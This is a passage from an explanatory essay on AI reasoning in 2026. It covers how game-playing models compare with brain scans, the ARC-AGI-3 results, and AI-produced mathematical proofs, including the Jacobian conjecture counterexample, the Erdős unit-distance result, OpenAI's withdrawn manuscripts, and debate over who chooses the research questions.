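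For the brain comparison, the researchers gave seven of the models the screens each person had seen. They recorded each model's internal activity before it wrote anything, then fitted a statistical model to predict the brain scans from this activity. On scans left out of the fitting, predictions based on the strongest models correlated with activity in visual areas at about 0.07 to 0.10. The best network trained by reinforcement learning stayed below 0.015. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1 percent of the variation, but fMRI is noisy, and studies of people listening to stories have found similar values. The same kind of language model with random weights did far worse, so the match depended on what the models had learned in training.

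Shuffling the order of a model's activity made its predictions of brain activity much worse, so the match followed the game from moment to moment. Giving the model more hints or cutting its record of earlier play to a tenth made little difference. Learning a rule requires using earlier events, so a match that hardly depends on them probably doesn't reflect learning. Botos and colleagues conclude that it reflects how the models represent the current state of the game, not how they plan or learn. The model that best predicted brain activity was not the best player. In their abstract, they call reasoning models "compelling computational accounts of human learning and decision making", but this goes further than the brain data allow, since the evidence about learning comes from the moves.

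### From these games to other rules

Astra's score would mean less if OpenAI had trained it on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In one of the earlier grid tests, a Gemini model referred to colors by ARC's own number code, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code, so its training data had evidently included ARC puzzles. A company could also generate millions of lookalike games and train a model on its own successful attempts at them. Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorizing answers but not from practicing on similar games.

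ARC Prize tried to make such practice less useful by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. It doesn't discuss in its report on Astra whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. If OpenAI did, Astra might resemble Lake and Baroni's network, which learned new languages from a familiar family but failed on phrases outside it. McClelland could accept such training, since school also prepares people for new problems by having them practice old ones. But the score would then measure how well a model can learn the kinds of rules it has practiced, and testing how far the skill extends would require games by other designers, in other formats.

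Even for a system without special training, these games cover a narrow range. ARC Prize points out that their rules are fixed and their goals closed-ended, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. The benchmark's designers call one of the tested skills "goal-setting", but they chose the goal of every game and hid it for the player to find. Finding it is more than any of the earlier systems had to do, but it doesn't require the player to decide what is worth pursuing.

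The action count also leaves out the cost of computation. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. By the benchmark's measure, Astra learned from less experience than people did, but it cost far more per game.

What Astra learned in a game also stayed outside its weights. In another test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game called tu93, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for moving guards as new levels introduced them. Its learning was cumulative, but only within one game. On the Standard harness, a model's notes last only as long as the game, and neither harness changes the weights. The human testers played about nine games in a 90-minute session and could take what they had learned into the next one. ARC Prize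 could test whether a model also benefits from earlier games by letting it keep its notes between games and checking whether it needs fewer actions in the ninth than in the first.

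## Open problems in mathematics and the choice of what to work on

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has a goal that people can reach. A mathematician working on an open problem has no such assurance, because the statement may be false, or nobody may yet have the ideas to settle it. McClelland's long-term standard was a system that could recognize an unsolved problem and organize a long effort to solve it. During 2026, language models settled questions that had been open for decades, but people had chosen most, and perhaps all, of those questions.

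### A counterexample anyone can check

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years, was false. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one point into another by adding and multiplying its coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the entire map.

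The post, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces, contains a map that takes x, y and z to three new numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, no two points could end up in the same place. But these three do:

| Starting point (x, y, z) | First number | Second number | Third number |
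|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, −16) | −16 + 16 = 0 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, −1, 5) | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 |
| (−1, 2, 8) | −8 + 8 = 0 | 2 − 24 + 24 = 2 | −2 − 6 + 8 = 0 |

The map sends more than one point to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. Checking this takes a few minutes, and checking the determinant takes about a page of algebra. Finding the map was much harder, because its terms have to cancel in just the right way. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Andrew Lampinen's *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, considered the construction "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

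Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for suggesting the problem, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable for working on it during the World Cup final. Anthropic has not fully explained how Fable, a general-purpose model, found the map. Fable may have written programs to help find it. The result is not in doubt. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* using the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument. Others posted checks in Lean, a similar program, on the day of the announcement.

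### A problem about distances, solved with number theory

The unit distance problem shows the reasoning involved more clearly. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős found more pairs by using a finer grid. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, the point (8, 1) is √65 away from the origin, because 64 + 1 = 65. So is (7, 4), because 49 + 16 = 65. Changing the signs and the order of the coordinates gives 16 such points. If we shrink the grid so that √65 becomes one unit, almost every point in a large grid has 16 neighbors at distance one. Each pair involves two points, so n points give about 8n pairs.

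The number 65 works well because of its factors. If i is the square root of −1, then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which correspond to the two kinds of point above. Including another suitable prime, 17, doubles the number of neighbors to 32. But each new prime makes the distance longer, so the grid needs many more points to contain it. The number of neighbors therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better.

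In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. The model's proof replaces numbers of the form a + bi with more complicated number systems, algebraic number fields, whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length one. For infinitely many values of n, it gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny at first, since n^0.014 is only about 25 when n is 10^100, but Erdős had thought that a gain of any fixed power of n was impossible.

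This plan works only if suitable number fields exist. The model proved that they do, using methods that number theorists knew well but nobody had expected to matter for distances in the plane. Proving their existence is a subgoal in McClelland's sense, because it matters here only because the rest of the proof depends on it. OpenAI calls the solution autonomous, so the model seems to have set the subgoal itself.

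OpenAI chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems it used to test the model. The company says the model was not specially trained for mathematics and had no added software for searching through proof strategies. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asked whether they had learned anything new about discrete geometry from the proof and answered with "a moderated yes".

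OpenAI followed this in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Some mathematicians who have studied such results find them less original than the announcements suggest. Scientific American traces the key step in one result by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". This is a mild criticism, since combining known ideas is a large part of mathematical research, but it suggests that much of these models' success comes from drawing on a wide range of literature and working on a problem for a long time.

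### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Companies can announce their models' successes without reporting how often the models fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an attempt to measure both. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open because he considered them important and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could use a computer algebra system and an offline collection of papers, but not the internet. To succeed, it had to write a proof or disproof that passed a check in Lean.

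Astra solved two of the problems. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more problems, for a total of five. Every solution to those three cost more than $300, so the original limit would have ruled them out. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems it solved, but in none of its 172 attempts at the other 63. If its average chance on those 63 had been even 2 percent per attempt, it would have had a 97 percent chance of at least one success. A few more attempts at the same budget would therefore probably not have solved many more problems.

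Formal proof is also a demanding requirement. The unit distance proof is 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relies on. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems and still run out of money while translating it into a formal proof.

### What the 722 manuscripts contain

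On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported a solution or significant progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate is higher than Astra's on Bloom's list, but the two aren't comparable because the problems and models were different and many of OpenAI's results have no formal proof. OpenAI has not released the problems its model failed on.

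According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's strongest public service. So any planning these proofs needed happened mostly within one long run of the model, without a harness dividing the work among agents. A month earlier, OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

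The checking is incomplete. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. A sign error in a proof caused the withdrawal, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts to repair or clarify their arguments. About 42 percent of the main results have a version in Lean.

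Mathematicians' opinions of the rest vary, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. A proof that experts can't follow may be correct, but they can't learn its method from it.

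Even a proof in Lean leaves something for people to check. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the code does contain a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

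Proof assistants let researchers see subgoals more clearly than a chain of thought does, because each intermediate statement, or *lemma*, has to be exact. Suppose a system must prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. It might write this outline:

1. n³ − n is divisible by 2.
2. n³ − n is divisible by 3.
3. A number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6, so the theorem follows.

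In Lean, the system can leave the proofs of the first two lines blank and still check that the theorem follows from those lines. It then tries to prove each line as a separate, easier problem.

Checking the outline doesn't show that the lemmas are true. A system could instead propose that n³ − n is always divisible by 12. The theorem would follow, so the outline would pass, but no one could prove the lemma, because 2³ − 2 is 6, which is not divisible by 12. A Countdown solver can waste time on an impossible target in the same way. The system has to detect that it is making no progress and propose something else.

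DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released in 2025, uses outlines of this kind. A large general-purpose model broke each theorem into lemmas, and a smaller model tried to prove them. DeepSeek then combined the outlines with the completed proofs to train a single model to do both jobs.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for the next step of a proof in Lean, and some steps replace the current goal with several smaller ones. If it used induction on the problem above, for example, it would have to prove both that the claim holds for n = 0 and that it still holds when n increases by 1. That increase adds 3n(n + 1), which is divisible by 6 because either n or n + 1 is even. AlphaProof has to choose induction, but the rules of logic then determine the two goals. Inventing a useful lemma requires more initiative, since 2 and 3 don't appear in the theorem about 6.

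### Two Olympiads

In 2024, DeepMind's system performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. A language model then guided a search through possible formal steps.

A year later, several language models reached the gold-medal standard while reasoning in ordinary language. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes OpenAI's attempt. The company gave an experimental model the problems under competition conditions, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no internet, code or other tools. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. Three former medalists graded its written proofs. OpenAI ran the test itself and disclosed little about how it trained the model.

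Lampinen says that performance "actually improved by removing strict symbolic structure built into the system", but language models had also improved in the year between the two results, and the problems were different. A fair test would give the same model the same problems with and without the requirement to work in Lean. The 2025 result does show that a network can write proofs at this level without a formal system checking its steps as it works.

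### Tools, or half of the machine?

Lampinen thinks the mathematical results support the 1986 account of reasoning with outside symbols. He argues that a network learns to use symbol systems such as equations and Lean as tools, and then partly internalizes them. The network's sense of which patterns matter and which path to take directs the proof. He points out that professional mathematicians also make mistakes in strictly symbolic work, and that the Jacobian conjecture was notorious for its failed proofs. Such mistakes would be odd if human reasoning ran on a built-in logic.

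Other researchers credit combining neural networks with symbolic programs. Gary Marcus argued in a 2025 essay that models such as OpenAI's o3 had accidentally vindicated this *neurosymbolic* approach, because they used tools such as code interpreters to overcome the limits of pure language models.

One way to test the two readings is to take the tools away. OpenAI's Olympiad model found the proofs without any, and the unit distance proof appeared in ordinary language before the Lean version. Both facts favor Lampinen's view of where the ideas come from. So does the sign error in the withdrawn manuscripts, which is the kind of mistake one would expect from a system that has learned to imitate formal reasoning without having a formal system inside it.

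The neurosymbolic reading is better at explaining why anyone should believe the longest proofs. A mathematician can check the Jacobian map by hand and read 18 pages about distances, but nobody can check a million-line argument this way, so the proof checker is an essential part of the result. Symbolic programs may also have contributed more to the search than the announcements reveal. Astra had a computer algebra system in Epoch AI's tests, and OpenAI has not said whether it used proof checkers to train its Olympiad model.

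Internalization is the least certain part of Lampinen's account. To show that a model had internalized a symbol system, researchers would have to train it with the system, take the system away, and find that it reasoned better than a model that had never used it. None of the 2026 results includes this comparison.

### Who picks the question

In its announcement of the unit distance result, OpenAI described AI's role as searching, suggesting and checking, and people's role as picking the important problems, interpreting the answers and choosing the next questions. In September, when the company said it had built an automated research intern, it also wrote that "people still set our research priorities".

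The choice of which problem to work on can have little to do with mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. These are seven questions, including Navier–Stokes, that each carry a million-dollar prize.

The October manuscripts contain the best hint of a system finding its own questions. Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model had posed some of the problems itself, saying these were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked about this.

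OpenAI's statement that it gave the model about 4,000 problems doesn't rule this out, because a model could have written some of them earlier. If one did, we would also need to know how much freedom it had. A model asked for a thousand open questions in algebra has more freedom than Absolute Zero, which wrote problems of three set kinds, but it still hasn't chosen to work on algebra. The prompts would show what happened. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, an independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI has recommended publishing all the prompts along with the models' reasoning. OpenAI has published summaries of the reasoning for ten results.

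Training a model to choose well would also be hard. A proof checker can verify a proof, but it can't measure whether the theorem was worth proving. Absolute Zero rewarded its problem-setter for writing problems of suitable difficulty, but a research question of suitable difficulty can still be pointless. Bloom chose his 68 problems by judgment, and Epoch AI calls the selection highly subjective. Sawin chose a worthwhile question on a smaller scale when he read the model's proof and asked how large δ could be.

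In an open letter, 28 Fields Medal winners warned that AI companies' use of open problems to test new models could close lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). An open problem is useful partly because of what people discover while they are stuck on it. A system would also have to consider this to choose its own problems well.

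Outside mathematics, research often has no exact test of success, even after somebody has chosen the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who knew the questions best, rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly.

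### A long effort by a person and a model

The closest match to the long effort that McClelland's standard requires came in November, when Alpöge said he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, made in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and many mathematicians consider it the most important open problem in their field.

Alpöge chose the approach and the problem, which had attracted him since he was a student. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how he and Claude divided the work. He began with a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with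 the crucial steps and writes that it "far outpaced me" near the end.

He released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Mathlib Initiative and the organization that develops Lean endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture a day later. Mathematicians still have to understand it. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet and at least two years of scrutiny before it awards the prize.

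This is the kind of joint work that McClelland hoped networks would learn from. A person found the problem and a promising direction, and a model joined the work and eventually led it. But Alpöge now has to learn from the result. He describes a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages as unreadable, and says he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. He warns that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". He plans to study the argument until he can write it properly for others.
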